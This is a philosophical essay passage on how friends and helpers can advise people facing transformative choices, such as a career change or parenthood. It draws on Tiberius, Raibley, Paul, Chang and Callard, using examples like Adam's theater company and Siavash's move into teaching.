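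It also raises a difficulty. *Values as Stars to Steer By* (Matthews, 2019) quotes a passage from the book in which Tiberius asks how people can tell which way to go when several lives would be equally good for them. In the 2014 paper, she answers that helpers need only a way to tell whether a particular change would improve this person's life, not a complete picture of the ideal life.

### Jane and her novels

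Tiberius says that a helper should find out three things:

1. What the person's core values are.
2. How well the person is succeeding by them.
3. How likely the present course is to lead to high total fulfillment over time.

To work out what could improve, the helper then considers which other values or specifications would fit together better, which changes the person can make, and how the person sees their own good.

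Tiberius gives the example of Jane, who values creativity and accomplishment and has dedicated herself to writing novels. She has no talent for it and is destined to be frustrated. Her core values are fine, but writing novels isn't fulfilling them, so a friend should look for another way for her to be creative and accomplish something. She might practice an art she has more talent for, or come to see the creative side of something she already does well.

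This is kinder than telling Jane to give up, and more likely to work, because it starts from things she wants. But it depends on the friend having identified her core values correctly. If Jane loves fiction in particular, pottery won't be much of a substitute. In the example, Jane also has no talent by stipulation, but a real friend would have to judge her talent from a few manuscripts and could misjudge it.

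Tiberius recognizes that helpers often don't know what a good life would be for the person, what form it could take, what changes it would require, or whether the person could make them. She recommends learning more, being cautious, and relying where possible on what almost everyone values, such as health, friendship, comfort and security. The last recommendation helps most when someone is ill or short of money. Shireen can safely assume that Siavash needs sleep, friends and enough money for rent in either career, but that doesn't help her decide which career to recommend.

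Trying to imagine the other person's position may not help much either. In a passage that Matthews quotes, Tiberius warns that people asked to put themselves in someone else's shoes tend to imagine being themselves in different circumstances. If Charlie loves being a father, he may feel sorry for a childless Adam only because he is imagining how much he would miss his own children.

### When a helper may discount someone's values

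Even a helper who is right about a person's mistaken values should usually respect them. Interference can damage the friendship and cause pain. Tiberius points out that success by the standards of an unsuitable value also tends to bring pleasure and a sense of accomplishment, which the person would lose. She thinks it can make sense to discount, ignore or override someone's current values under four conditions:

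1. The values are truly harmful.
2. The person could change.
3. The helper has a suitable relationship with the person, which depends on intimacy, trust, skill in raising difficult subjects and how far their lives are intertwined.
4. The helper knows enough to judge these things.

The conditions become stricter as the help becomes more intrusive. Whether they are met is a matter of judgment, and meeting one well doesn't always make up for meeting another poorly. Former spouses may know each other better than anyone else does and still be in no position to advise, because neither trusts the other's motives. Many parents want only what is good for their children but still see them as they were when they were young.

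Someone whose life is in danger from a drug addiction or a cult may well meet the first condition. Siavash's fondness for restaurants doesn't meet it, and Adam's reluctance to give up his evenings wouldn't either, so Shireen and Charlie aren't justified in setting those values aside. Jane's case falls in between. If she will always want to be a novelist, trying at length to talk her out of it will probably do no good, even if her friend is right about her prose.

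Tiberius's harder example is Joe, a gay evangelical Christian whose church rejects his sexuality. If he also wants satisfying romantic relationships, his core values conflict. Tiberius says that as his friend she would probably try to persuade him to join a different church. But he may be unable to stop believing that living as a gay man leads to damnation, or he may not care very much about romance. He may also conclude from her suggestion that she doesn't understand his faith, and so lose one of the few people he can talk to. Tiberius considers it a strength of her theory that it explains why such cases are difficult. That is fair, but Joe's friend would still have to decide what to say to him.

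### Large changes

The set of good lives open to someone changes as they make choices. Tiberius says that early on, a person might find roughly equal fulfillment as a teacher, a doctor or a baker. By the time someone has practiced law for 20 years, training and specialization have changed what they can succeed at. Tiberius doesn't deny that a lawyer could be better off retraining as a doctor in mid-career, but the fulfillment they could expect is different from what it would have been at the start.

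On this view, Siavash's years in finance matter to his choice even if Pettigrew's principle about past sacrifices is wrong and he owes nothing to his younger self. Those years gave him skills he may not use in a classroom, and perhaps enough savings to afford to teach. Shireen should consider how well he could do as a teacher if he started now, rather than how good a teacher he would have been if he had started at 22.

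The need for stability also matters for large changes, since people can't succeed by standards they keep abandoning. If Siavash took up a new vocation every two years, he would probably never get far in any. This is an argument against changing often, but a single change that he stuck with for 30 years could leave him with very stable values. Tiberius also warns that people can be too slow to change.

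Tiberius thinks that most people need to revise the standards they apply to their values more than they need to replace the values themselves. As she told the University of Minnesota Alumni Association, people aren't likely to change the basic things that matter to them, but they can adapt how those things matter. A musician who can no longer play at a high level might do well to make listening the standard. Tiberius suggests that someone who measured career success by raises and promotions in their twenties may do better, near retirement, to think of what they have contributed to a larger project. The lesson for helpers is to try the smaller change first. Before Shireen encourages Siavash to leave the city, she might ask whether he could stay and care less about his bonus.

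Parenthood fits this pattern less neatly. Tiberius says that people's values change profoundly once they have children, because they suddenly value the child, their relationship with the child and their identity as a parent. In the theory's terms, some of this change may be a new specification of a core value Adam already has, which would be consistent with the small average changes in new parents' general goals.

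Tiberius thinks that once people have children, all their most fulfilling lives are almost certainly ones in which they enjoy being parents and their children are healthy and happy. So if Adam has a child, it will be fairly clear that Charlie should help him be a father and enjoy it, even if the two of them used to agree that Adam would be better off without children.

But Tiberius adds that many people, before they become parents, could still go on to live good lives without children. This leaves open whether her theory can rank those lives against lives with children. Charlie can truthfully tell Adam that he can't imagine a good life for himself without his own children, but he would mislead Adam by offering that as evidence that Adam needs a child to live well.

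## Whether value-fulfillment theory can choose between two lives with different values

Suppose Adam is 35 and has spent ten years building up a small theater company with friends. If he stays childless, the company will remain the center of his life and he will take it on tour. If he has a child, he will leave within two years, the company will close, and he will come to care more about his child than he ever did about the theater. In either life, he would do well by the values he would have then. His case is a harder test for value-fulfillment theory than the case of Jane's novels, because Jane is failing at something and Adam wouldn't be.

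The theory judges a life by the person's own values. Adam's values would differ between the two lives, so Charlie needs to know which ones to count. He has at least four options. Tiberius and Jason Raibley, her co-author on the recent handbook chapter, have published arguments that bear on which option to choose, but neither philosopher divides the options into these four or applies them to Adam.

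### Four ways to count fulfillment

Charlie could count only the values that Adam has now. Closing the company would then be a serious loss, and a child would make up for it only to the extent that Adam already wants to be a father. Tiberius gives this approach some support in a passage quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, where she writes that what is good for her must be "something I can see as good for me". But the approach would make fatherhood bad for Adam before the birth and good for him afterwards, once he had a father's values, so Charlie's advice would reverse.

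Raibley (2013), in *Values, Agency, and Welfare*, raises a similar difficulty for John Rawls's view that a person's ideal life is the one they would prefer if fully informed and rational. Raibley asks whether to apply this test at 18, 50 or 85, since people's preferences change with age for reasons other than new information. Charlie could answer that 35 is special because that is when Adam is choosing. This explains why the decision belongs to Adam at 35, but not why his values at 35 should determine how well his life is going at 60.

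Alternatively, Charlie could count each value for as long as Adam holds it. Raibley states a precise version of this view, then revises it. On that version, it is directly good for people to knowingly realize one of their current values through their own activity, and directly bad for them to fail. Each success or failure counts in proportion to how important the value is to the person at the time, and the value of a whole life is mainly the sum of these episodes. Charlie would judge the theater life and the life as a father each by the values Adam would hold while living it, and recommend whichever had the larger sum. If the company closed after Adam had stopped caring about it, that would not count against fatherhood.

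Raibley defends counting later values with the case of a 29-year-old dissident who cares most about democratic reform. She stages a protest, knowing she will spend years in prison for it. Critics say theories like his must treat the protest as the best thing for her, since it expresses her deepest values, and so can't recognize it as a sacrifice. Raibley replies that what is best for her also depends on the values she will come to have if she protests, and on how fully she realizes them. He takes the idea from Chris Heathwood, who defends desire theories in the same way. If Raibley is right, Adam's future love for his child also counts, even though Adam doesn't feel it yet.

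A third option is to treat abandoned projects as losses. Adam will have put ten years into a company that closed, and that may seem to make his life worse even if he no longer minds. In *Atomism and Holism in the Theory of Personal Well-being*, Raibley describes a view that supports this, Douglas Portmore's idea that achieving a goal is worth more to people the more they have sacrificed for it, and that failing is correspondingly worse. In *Welfare over Time and the Case for Holism*, Raibley (2012) objects that if we simply add up successes, lives of incoherent plans and rapidly changing projects go surprisingly well.

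On this option, Charlie would lean toward the company, and more strongly the longer Adam had worked on it. But Adam's other abandoned hopes would count too. If he had wanted a large family at 20, staying childless would leave that wish unfulfilled.

Franklin-Hall asks a similar question about Ms. Bell, who enjoys giving her possessions away to neighbors and friends, although keeping them in the family used to mean a lot to her. His test is whether someone can still understand what they used to value. Adam certainly could, so by that test he would have revised his values, and the company's closing would no longer be bad for him.

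Antti Kauppinen's more modest view, which Raibley also describes, avoids this objection. Kauppinen thinks achievements are worth more when later ones build on earlier ones, and less when they are unrelated. Charlie could ask what Adam would carry over from the theater into family life. If Adam became a father and put on plays at his daughter's school, for example, he wouldn't have wasted his ten years in the theater.

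Finally, Charlie could count only appropriate values. These have to suit the person's feelings and, as Tiberius told the University of Minnesota Alumni Association, be achievable in their circumstances. If Adam could never bear a parent's daily routine, or if the company had no chance of surviving, Charlie could rule out one of the lives. But if both lives would suit Adam, Charlie couldn't recommend one over the other.

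| What Charlie counts | His advice to Adam |
|---|---|
| Only the values Adam has now | Stay childless, unless he already wants a child more than he wants the company |
| Each value for as long as Adam holds it | Choose the life with more success by its own values |
| Success over the whole life, with abandoned projects as losses | Lean toward the company, more strongly the longer he has worked on it |
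| Only appropriate values | Avoid a life that would suit him badly; no advice if both would suit him |

Tiberius's account fits best with a combination of the second and fourth options. She counts success only while the person still believes in the standards, looks at fulfillment over a lifetime, and sets unsuitable values aside. On that interpretation, Charlie should rule out any life that would suit Adam badly, then compare how much fulfillment each remaining life would contain.

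### Comparing success at different things

It is hard to compare how well two lives fulfill different values. A theater company succeeds by putting on good productions that people come to see, while a father succeeds by being close to his child and helping them grow up well. It isn't obvious that any number of sold-out shows equals a good relationship with a teenager.

Charlie might hope to compare how important each value is to the Adam who holds it. In *Well-Being and the Priority of Values*, Raibley (2010) suggests that a value's importance depends on how strong the person's attitude is and how stably they identify with it. He doesn't offer a full theory of how to weigh values, and he mentions another philosopher's doubts that anyone could. Even if Charlie could measure strength of feeling within each life, he would still face Pettigrew's difficulty of putting two selves on one scale.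 Tiberius does without fine comparisons, but then Charlie can rank the lives only if one is far better than the other.

Raibley has a more promising answer, which is to stop adding and compare each life with a model. He calls the model agential flourishing, meaning that a person functions well as someone who guides their life by their own values. In its most developed form, in the 2013 paper, the flourishing person has these features:

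- They have many values and realize them through their own activity.
- They are likely to go on doing so if circumstances change, because they are healthy, reasonably happy and of sound judgment.
- Their values fit together over time and change in response to experience.
- Their values conflict little with their feelings and drives.

The more closely a person resembles this model, the better they are doing. The model isn't about theater or children, so Charlie can use it to judge both lives. He might expect Adam to be chronically exhausted and conflicted as a father, but healthy and absorbed in his work as a director. That would count in favor of the company, and Charlie wouldn't have to decide whether theater matters more than children.

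Raibley's account also differs from Tiberius's in what it counts as good in itself. For Tiberius, health matters mainly because people value it and need it to do other things they value. Raibley counts being healthy and reasonably happy as part of doing well, because these states make up a person's ability to go on realizing their values. He also requires success to come through the person's own efforts. If Adam's child thrived only because of a devoted grandmother, Raibley would not count that as Adam's achievement, however much it pleased Adam.

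The model works best when the lives differ a great deal. If the director would be healthier and the father less conflicted, Charlie would need to know how to weigh health against inner peace, and Raibley gives no rule for that. In the 2010 paper, he holds that different ways of life can be equally good for different people, such as those who put family above everything and those who stay single and enjoy the city. Adam could become either kind of person, and he might flourish as either.

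### Values that are easy to satisfy

Another drawback of adding up success is that people can raise the total by coming to care about easier things. Suppose a childless Adam gradually loses interest in the theater and comes to value a tidy house and quiet evenings, which he gets almost every day. As a father, he would have demanding standards and often fall short of them. A plain total could then favor the quiet life only because his values in it would be easier to fulfill.

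Raibley uses this objection against rival theories. A person can get more desire satisfaction by learning to want what they already have, and can become more satisfied with life by lowering their standards. He thinks value-fulfillment theory is less vulnerable because it is harder to change what one really cares about. That is usually true, but transformative choices are among the few ways people do change what they care about, so his reply is weakest for these choices.

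*Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* illustrates the problem with a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Richard Arneson. A man loves his spouse, family and friends, and is devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. He can take a pill that would remove these attachments and make him want only to learn about the world. He would leave everyone, live modestly and read science obsessively, and he would be happier over his lifetime than if he refused. If what matters is his total success by whatever values he has at the time, and he would succeed more often with his new values, he should take the pill.

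Raibley accepts a result of this kind. Parfit imagined a drug that gives people a strong desire for another injection every morning. The injections are neither pleasant nor painful, and they are always available. Raibley says satisfying this desire wouldn't benefit people who don't identify with it. But in a footnote he considers a drug that would also make them stably value the injections, and he concedes that taking it could benefit them. He thinks any theory based on people's own attitudes must accept something similar.

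In Raibley's later model, a flourishing person's values respond to experience and do not appear for no reason. Values that come from a pill have nothing to do with what the person has learned about the world, so they count as a defect even if the person succeeds by their standards. Adam's love for his child would do better on this test because it would grow as he got to know a real person. Raibley does not make this argument about parents himself, but applying his model this way gives one of the better reasons for treating fatherhood differently from the pill.

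It doesn't help with the tidy house, though, because people often come to prefer quiet evenings after years of experience, without any manipulation. Raibley imagines an extreme case, a woman alone in a concrete bunker who values only electrical stimulation of her brain. He doubts that she could keep having values at all, because without other people or a changing environment she might lose the ability to think about who she wants to be. Adam wouldn't face that risk by staying at home with a book.

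Charlie could also point out that Adam wouldn't want to become someone who asks so little of life. The philosopher Voorhoeve makes a related point against measuring welfare by satisfied preferences. People care which preferences they have, and they can change their minds about which ones are good for them to have. Adam therefore has a reason to resist easy values now, but he might later change his mind and approve of them entirely.

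So the theory needs some limit on easy values. The simplest is to judge a life only by standards that the person would still respect after thinking about the alternatives. Charlie might ask Adam whether he would be content with the quiet life if he clearly remembered what it was like to open a play. This test would exclude some forms of resignation but not a sincere, well-informed change of mind, and it is hard to see why a theory based on Adam's own values should exclude that.

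### Feelings that the choice may change

Ruling out unsuitable lives looks easier than comparing suitable ones. Raibley discusses Claudia, an example from the philosopher Daniel Haybron. She is a rich and admired attorney who is also stressed, short-tempered and mildly depressed. She could be happy teaching or painting, and would find either worthwhile, but she prefers wealth and status and doesn't regret her choice. Raibley thinks she isn't doing especially well, because her values conflict with her emotional nature and she hasn't changed them in response. If Siavash's city job affects him in the same way, Shireen has a reason to encourage him to leave, even if he says he is happy with his salary.

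Raibley reports that Tiberius and Alexandra Plakias had argued that an activity isn't fully someone's value if it suits their feelings badly, because the bad fit makes their commitment unstable. He replies that some badly fitting values are quite stable. He discusses Nomy Arpaly's character Lynn, who is horrified to discover that she is a lesbian and makes it a principle never to act on her desires. Lynn might hold to that principle for life. Raibley thinks the conflict between her principle and her desires is bad for her in itself, even if it never changes her mind. If he is right, Shireen shouldn't assume that Siavash's job suits him just because he has stuck with it.

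But Adam's feelings may change along with his values. He may find small children tedious now, which suggests that fatherhood would suit him badly, but find his daughter fascinating two years after her birth. If Charlie goes by Adam's current feelings, he favors Adam's present self, which the second option was meant to avoid. If he goes by the feelings Adam would have later, almost any life that changes Adam thoroughly enough will count as suiting him.

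The happy slave, an example from Tiberius's book cited in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, shows why that is troubling. A woman might come to value a life of slavery because she has adapted to oppression. According to the theory, her life, like that of the person who counts blades of grass, could go well for her under certain conditions. A helper can criticize her values only by appealing to other things she cares about, and fewer of these remain the more completely she adapts.

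Raibley's solution is to consider only feelings and drives that can't easily change. Boredom with other people's toddlers is poor evidence, since it often disappears with one's own. A lifelong need for long periods alone or a history of coping badly without sleep is better evidence. Charlie could ask Adam which of his traits have lasted through earlier upheavals, such as leaving home or starting the company. Charlie would still be guessing, because nobody knows in advance exactly which of Adam's reactions will change.

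Fabian's psychological extension of Tiberius's theory is most useful here. Fabian draws on self-discrepancy theory, which concerns the distress people feel when they fall short of who they want to be or think they ought to be. He also draws on self-determination theory, which distinguishes goals that people have made their own from goals they pursue under pressure, and on research into contingencies of self-worth, the areas of life in which people need to succeed to think well of themselves.

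Charlie could use these ideas to ask Adam whether he wants a child or would feel like a failure without one, and whether he would keep running the company if nobody admired him for it. If Adam's answers showed that one of the two values came mostly from pressure or shame, that would be a reason to doubt that the value was appropriate. Fabian's account can therefore improve how a helper rules out lives. It helps less with ranking the lives that remain, because Adam could make either set of values fully his own.

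Tiberius's work with the psychologist Colin DeYoung doesn't settle the choice either. On the *Books & Papers* page of her website, Tiberius summarizes their theory that well-being is the fulfillment of psychologically integrated values. Psychologists might one day be able to measure how integrated a person's values are. But if the director and the father both scored highly, Charlie would learn only that both lives would suit his brother, which he already assumed.

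### What the change itself costs

Even if the change is good, Adam would spend a year or two still caring about the company while neglecting it, and he might not yet feel at home as a father. If each value counts for as long as he holds it, this period contains real failures, weighted by how much the theater still matters to him. Two bad years would rarely decide the matter for someone with another forty years to live, but three years of retraining as a teacher might decide it for someone who is 60.

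The greater risk is that Adam's values will change only partly. He may love his child and still miss the theater for the rest of his life. This is quite possible, since psychologists have found small average changes in new parents' goals. In that case the loss wouldn't shrink as he adapts, and Charlie should count it for as long as Adam cares about the theater. Charlie could help by asking what it would take for the company to survive on one evening a week. If it could, Adam would avoid most of the loss.

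Philosophers disagree about whether a bad period in a life matters beyond its length. Raibley describes several views about the order of events in a life. The nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano thought that a life that improves is better than one that declines, even if both contain the same amount of good. Joshua Glasgow thinks that a fall from a high level of well-being to a low one is bad in itself. Adam's life as a father might start with a fall and then improve. On Glasgow's view, the fall would count against the change, while on Brentano's, the recovery might count in its favor.

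Dale Dorsey doubts that order matters in this general way. If two lives are both very good throughout, he sees no clear reason to prefer one that improves slightly to one that declines slightly. The definition of value fulfillment doesn't settle the dispute, because it requires success over time without giving some times more weight than others. Charlie would be wise not to base his advice on the order.

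He also shouldn't tell Adam that he would lose nothing if fatherhood were best for him. Raibley points out that even the best available action can harm someone, for example by leaving them maimed. Adam might lose sleep, health and the daily company of his friends. These would be losses even if fatherhood were the better life for him, and he may want help with them.

### What the theory can still settle

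The best defense of value-fulfillment theory starts with the claim that most hard choices are unlike Adam's. If Siavash gives away much of his salary because he wants above all to be useful, Shireen can ask how useful he would be in each career. That question is difficult but ordinary, and it lets her judge both lives by the same standard instead of comparing a financier's values with a teacher's.

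A helper can stretch this defense too far. Described abstractly enough, nearly any two lives express the same value, such as doing something worthwhile. A helper can check this by asking whether the person thinks success in one life would make up for the loss of the other. If Siavash says that helping thirty children to read would more than replace his donations, he probably has one value in two forms. If Adam says that neither a child nor the company could make up for the loss of the other, then calling both "creating something with people I love" hides the choice between them. This check extends what Tiberius says about specifications, and it depends on the person's present view, which could be mistaken.

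Other values are likely to matter in both lives. In *How Theories of Well-Being Can Help Us Help*, Tiberius expects health to remain important because people need it to pursue almost anything else, and happiness because it is a reason for valuing many other things. She warns helpers not to underestimate how useful such basic values can be. Charlie can ask how each life would affect Adam's friendships, his relationship with his partner and his ability to pay the rent. If the company is ruining his health and his marriage, he has a strong reason to leave it whether or not he has a child.

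Shared values can't always settle the choice either, because each life may fulfill different ones. Adam might have more friends as a director and closer family ties as a father. Tiberius lists both friendship and family among the things almost everyone values, but she doesn't say how much of one makes up for a lack of the other.

The theory can also choose between two lives when the values of one suit the person poorly. The University of Kansas reports Raibley's view that people should choose values that suit their temperament and make sense given their resources, background and culture. He says that jobs built around personal status, such as being a star attorney or a social media influencer, tend to leave people less fulfilled and more anxious and exhausted. This gives Shireen a reason to look closely at Siavash's job, but it doesn't prove that the job is bad for him. If teaching would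 exhaust him just as badly, it has no advantage in this respect.

Together, these considerations probably settle many choices between careers and some about parenthood. They don't settle Adam's choice, because both possible lives would suit him and would serve the common values about equally well, and he regards what they would fulfill as different in kind.

### How an objective-list theorist would decide

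Someone who believes in objective goods can avoid the problem of changing values by asking which life contains more friendship, knowledge, achievement and pleasure. On this view, it wouldn't matter that Adam would value different things as a father, and he couldn't improve his life merely by learning to want less.

The verdict depends on which goods are on the list. If raising a child is itself a basic good, Adam has a strong reason to become a father, and perhaps a decisive one. But the theorist would then have to say that a contentedly childless person's life lacks something important, even if they never wanted it and never will. Raibley cites Peter Railton, who thought it would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good" if that good failed to engage the person in any way. A helper who relied on such a list would also replace Adam's values with a fixed view of the good life,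 and most people would not want that from a brother.

Fewer people would object to a more general list of goods, but it would be less useful for choosing between lives. Both of Adam's possible lives contain love, achievement and pleasure, in different amounts. Raibley notes that it is very difficult to assign precise values to these goods in order to compare them, so a general list still faces a version of the common-measure problem.

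Some of these theorists also care about balance. Thomas Hurka, for example, thinks a well-rounded life is better than a narrow one with as much achievement. This view might favor having a child if Adam now does nothing but work on plays, or the company if he would become a father with no other interests. But Adam could correct either imbalance without changing his decision, by working less or keeping a hobby.

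Hybrid theorists count an objective good only if the person also wants or enjoys it. Their view avoids Railton's complaint but loses most of its advantage in this case, because Adam would want and enjoy what each life offered once he was living it. An objective-list theorist can reach a verdict that depends less on Adam's attitudes only by being willing to overrule them.

### When both lives remain

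If Charlie has ruled out neither life, he may have to admit that he can't say which would be better. Value-fulfillment theorists can defend this as the correct answer. Tiberius already holds that several lives can be roughly equally good for someone. She also says of Joe's case that a theory isn't worse for making a hard case look hard. That point seems to apply to Adam too, though she doesn't use it to defend giving no answer about whether to have a child.

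This defense has a gap, because Charlie would have to compare the two lives to know that they are roughly equal, and he had no way to compare them. A doctor who can't tell which of two drugs works better hasn't shown that they work equally well. Charlie, likewise, may have found only that he can't measure the difference between the lives.

Raibley's model partly solves this problem. Charlie can see without exact totals that Adam would be healthy, engaged and successful by his own standards in both lives, with no serious inner conflict in either. This shows that both lives are good. It is also some evidence that neither is far better, since a large difference in well-being should usually show up somewhere in the model. The two lives might still be equally good, differ slightly, or differ in a way that no scale could capture, and Charlie can't tell which.

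He should therefore decline only to rank the two lives. He can tell Adam what each life would need to go well, such as a partner who shares the night feeds or a friend who could take over the company's accounts. He can also say that he expects Adam to do well either way. He can't say that Adam's well-being requires a child or the company, and he couldn't justify pressing Adam toward either one as a way of saving him from a worse life.

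## Discovery, commitment and aspiration as grounds for choosing

Adam may have to choose between two good lives with no scale on which to compare them. Three philosophers have proposed ways of choosing that don't judge the options by either his present values or his later ones. L. A. Paul suggests asking whether he wants to find out who he would become. Ruth Chang thinks he can create a reason for one option by committing to it. Agnes Callard thinks people often work their way into new values over years rather than through a single decision.

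### Choosing to find out

Paul argues that people can't know beforehand what a transformative experience will be worth to them, but can know whether they value discovering it. In a passage that Paddy McQueen quotes in *Choosing to be changed*, she says that if you rationally choose to have a child, you do so "in order to discover who you'll become". Paul calls this kind of discovery "revelation" and thinks people should choose it for its own sake. In her view, someone who rationally declines must prefer not to find out.

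This lets Adam use ordinary decision theory after all. He compares the value of finding out how fatherhood would change him with the value of carrying on as he is, without having to put a value on fatherhood itself. It doesn't matter whether he approves now of the values he would acquire, or would approve of them later. Even if he became a resentful father, he would have made the discovery he chose to make.

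Charlie should then describe fatherhood honestly. He can tell Adam that it will probably change him and that nobody can say exactly how. He can ask whether Adam is curious about the person he would become, and whether he could be content never to know. He shouldn't promise that Adam will love being a father, because Adam might have a child for that reason and be disappointed.

Revelation works best as a reason for choosing when only one of the options is new. If Adam stays childless and takes his theater company on tour, ten years of touring may change him as well. Both lives then offer a discovery, and he can't tell which discovery is worth more without knowing what he would find. Discovery is also too broad a reason, since joining a sect or going to prison would reveal a new self too.

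Chang thinks Paul has replaced the problem with an easier one. She doubts that the choice to have a child is mainly about an experience, so she finds it even odder to treat it as a choice about knowing what that experience is like.

### Other people and one's own commitments

McQueen separates two versions of Paul's proposal. On the strong version, wanting revelation is the only rational ground for a transformative choice. On the weak version, it is the only rational ground for someone who wants to decide by what the future will feel like, and people who decide in other ways can have other grounds. McQueen thinks Paul holds the weak version, but that she stresses experience so much that a reader looking for guidance may come away with the strong one.

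A counterexample to the strong version is Julia, a doctor in a small English town who is thinking of working in a hospital in war-torn Syria. She can't know what that would be like or how it would change her. But she knows she values being a doctor and helping people in need, and this gives her a good reason to go, however it feels. McQueen says such reasons come from a person's practical identity, meaning the values, commitments and social roles they endorse. People rely on it in small choices too. Someone who misses a football match to sit with a friend whose mother has died goes because that is what a good friend does, without comparing the two evenings as experiences.

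McQueen also has a moral objection to choosing for the sake of revelation. We shouldn't be satisfied if an expectant mother said she had become pregnant to find out what being a parent was like, and a husband shouldn't be satisfied if his wife said the same about marrying him. Another critic, Shupe, objected to using revelation to decide whether a deaf child should have a cochlear implant, because what matters most is what the implant would be like for the child. Shupe seems to accept revelation as a reason in choices about oneself. McQueen replies that changing oneself usually affects a partner and a family, and that having a child affects the child. So Charlie might ask Adam how he would explain to his child, at age ten, why he had them.

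The moral objection is convincing, but the appeal to practical identity means judging the choice by the person's present values again. McQueen considers the reply that parenthood may change a person's identity, and asks why that should matter now if the person can neither predict nor control the change. That answer depends on the assumption that the person can do neither. If Charlie has good evidence that Adam would stop caring about the theater, Adam can't ignore it just because other changes are unpredictable.

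Adam's practical identity may also give him reasons on both sides, since he loves his company and values family life. McQueen then allows revelation as a tie-breaker, and resilience can be one too. Marcus Arvan has proposed that people who can't foresee how a choice will turn out should develop a general ability to cope with whatever happens. McQueen thinks nobody should marry in order to become more resilient, but someone who usually makes the best of things may let that settle a close choice. Charlie has known Adam all his life and can tell him how he has coped before.

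### Committing when the reasons run out

Chang distinguishes two ways in which a choice can change someone. Often, an event that follows the choice changes them. In 1999, an operation partly restored Mike May's sight after 43 years of blindness. He had been a record-breaking skier, but after the operation he had trouble picking out a can of Coke in a shop. People can also change themselves by making the choice. If a Hollywood plastic surgeon gives up her luxuries to volunteer in a war zone, Chang thinks she may be a different person as soon as she has chosen, before she has treated any patients.

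Chang's explanation relies on the idea that two options can be "on a par", meaning that they are comparable and neither is better, but they aren't equally good. She tests for this by imagining a small improvement to one option. If having a child and staying childless were exactly equal for Adam, adding a part-time nanny would make having a child the better option, so if it doesn't, the two aren't equal. Chang adds that flipping a coin is a reasonable way to choose between equal options, but seems an odd way to decide whether to become a parent.

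When options are on a par, Chang says that a person's "given" reasons have run out. These are the reasons that don't depend on the person's will, such as the good that a child would bring to Adam's life. Adam can then put himself behind a feature of one option, such as forming a bond with a child. In Chang's view, this commitment creates a new reason, which can make having a child what he has most reason to do. It also changes him from someone for whom the two lives were on a par into someone who has most reason to become a father.

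Chang argues that a commitment can decide only what given reasons leave open, so people cannot use this power to justify any choice they like. If having a child would make someone suicidal, no commitment could make it the right choice.

A helper who accepts this view should first help Adam work out whether his given reasons have run out. If they have, it is a mistake to keep looking for a fact that shows one life to be better, because there isn't one. Charlie could tell Adam to stop reading surveys about regret and ask him which part of each life he would stand behind on a bad day. He should then give Adam room to answer. If Adam had a child because all his friends were having them, Chang would say he had drifted into it. If he picked an option arbitrarily, she would say he had "plumped" for it. Parenthood might still transform him in either case, but he wouldn't have transformed himself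 through a commitment.

Chang thinks people can commit without realizing it, so Charlie may also notice a commitment that Adam has missed. Chang describes a man who sees himself as a swinging bachelor but would die for the person he has lived with for decades.

Chang accepts that commitment can create reasons only where the given ones have run out, and that if one option is better, the person should choose it. It is hard for a helper to tell which situation the person is in. The nanny test doesn't settle this, because someone who didn't know which life was better would respond in the same way, and would still not know after adding a part-time nanny to one option. The test is informative only once the person has compared the options about as well as they can. Siavash has never taught a class, so it is too early for him to conclude that teaching and finance are on a par.

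Later events can still change a person who has made a commitment. Adam might commit to the company and, after ten years on tour, wish he had a child. Chang thinks ordinary decision theory can handle such changes. Adam could follow his present preferences, informed by what he expects to prefer later. Or he could delay the choice or make it in small steps, as Ullmann-Margalit also suggested. The first method ultimately bases the choice on his present values. The second is close to what Callard describes, though she explains differently why it works.

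### Learning to value something

Callard starts from a puzzle she adapts from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If Siavash's new love of teaching followed from values he already had, he would only be working out what he cared about all along. If it had no connection with his old values, something other than himself would have changed him. Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, argues that people can also have an inkling of a value and work to grasp it more fully. She calls this aspiration. Aspirants see themselves as imperfect versions of the person they are trying to become, and judge their efforts by that person's standards.

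Callard's main example is a student who wants to learn to love classical music. The student promises herself a chocolate bar if she listens to the end, and pinches herself to stay awake. Someone who already loved music would need neither. Callard thinks the student's reason for listening has two sides. One appeals to the person she is now, who likes chocolate and wants a good grade. The other is the worth of music itself, which she will see properly only later. Callard (2016), in *Proleptic Reasons*, calls this a proleptic, or anticipatory, reason. She argues that it can't be derived from the student's current desires, because learning to value something new isn't a way of satisfying the values one already has.

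In an interview with Richard Marshall, Callard distinguished aspiration from ambition. Ambitious people already know what is good about the thing they want. If Siavash wanted to run a school for the status, he would be ambitious, because he knows from the city what status is worth to him.

Aspiration also differs from looking for a new specification of an old value, the kind of change that Valerie Tiberius recommends trying first. In an example of Callard's, someone who wants an entertaining evening knows why they are finishing work early, even if they haven't decided what to do. Aspirants don't yet fully know why they are doing what they do. If Siavash simply wants to be useful and is looking for the best way, Shireen can compare teaching with his donations. If he has glimpsed something in teaching that he can't yet describe, she has nothing to compare it with, and he needs a chance to learn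 more.

Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, doubts that any of this requires a special kind of reason. He used to hate running but wanted to enjoy it, because it took him outdoors and cleared his mind. As it got easier, he noticed new pleasures in it, and eventually he loved it for its own sake. He had ordinary reasons to run at every stage, and only the balance between them changed. The music student has ordinary reasons too, since she can see that people she respects love music, and she can want to understand why. This account makes aspiration less mysterious, and Katsafanas may well be right. But a helper could give much the same advice on either account, because on both, Siavash can have good reason to continue before he can say what is good about teaching.

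### Siavash and his mentor

Suppose Shireen introduces Siavash to Nasrin, who has taught math for 20 years. He spends a week of his winter holiday in her classroom and enjoys it, mainly because the pupils are funnier than his colleagues. In the spring he takes a day off every two weeks to teach a trial lesson. He thinks the first one goes very well because everybody laughs. Nasrin then shows him the exercise books, in which most of the class have added the fractions wrongly. He teaches the lesson to two more classes. By the summer he has stopped asking her whether the pupils liked him, and he spends the train journey home wondering why one boy always adds the denominators. He still can't fully explain what is good about teaching, but he can explain more than he could in the winter.

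Siavash needs a mentor because he can't yet judge his own lessons. In February he judged them as he would judge a party. Callard thinks this is typical, and that aspirants have to rely on other people's assessments until they understand the value themselves.

Nasrin serves a value that is still taking shape in Siavash. If she served only the values he had in February, she would have congratulated him on the laughter. He doesn't yet have a finished set of teacher's values for her to serve, and he might become a different kind of teacher from her. She uses what already moves him, such as his dislike of doing anything badly, to keep him going until he cares more about what the pupils learn.

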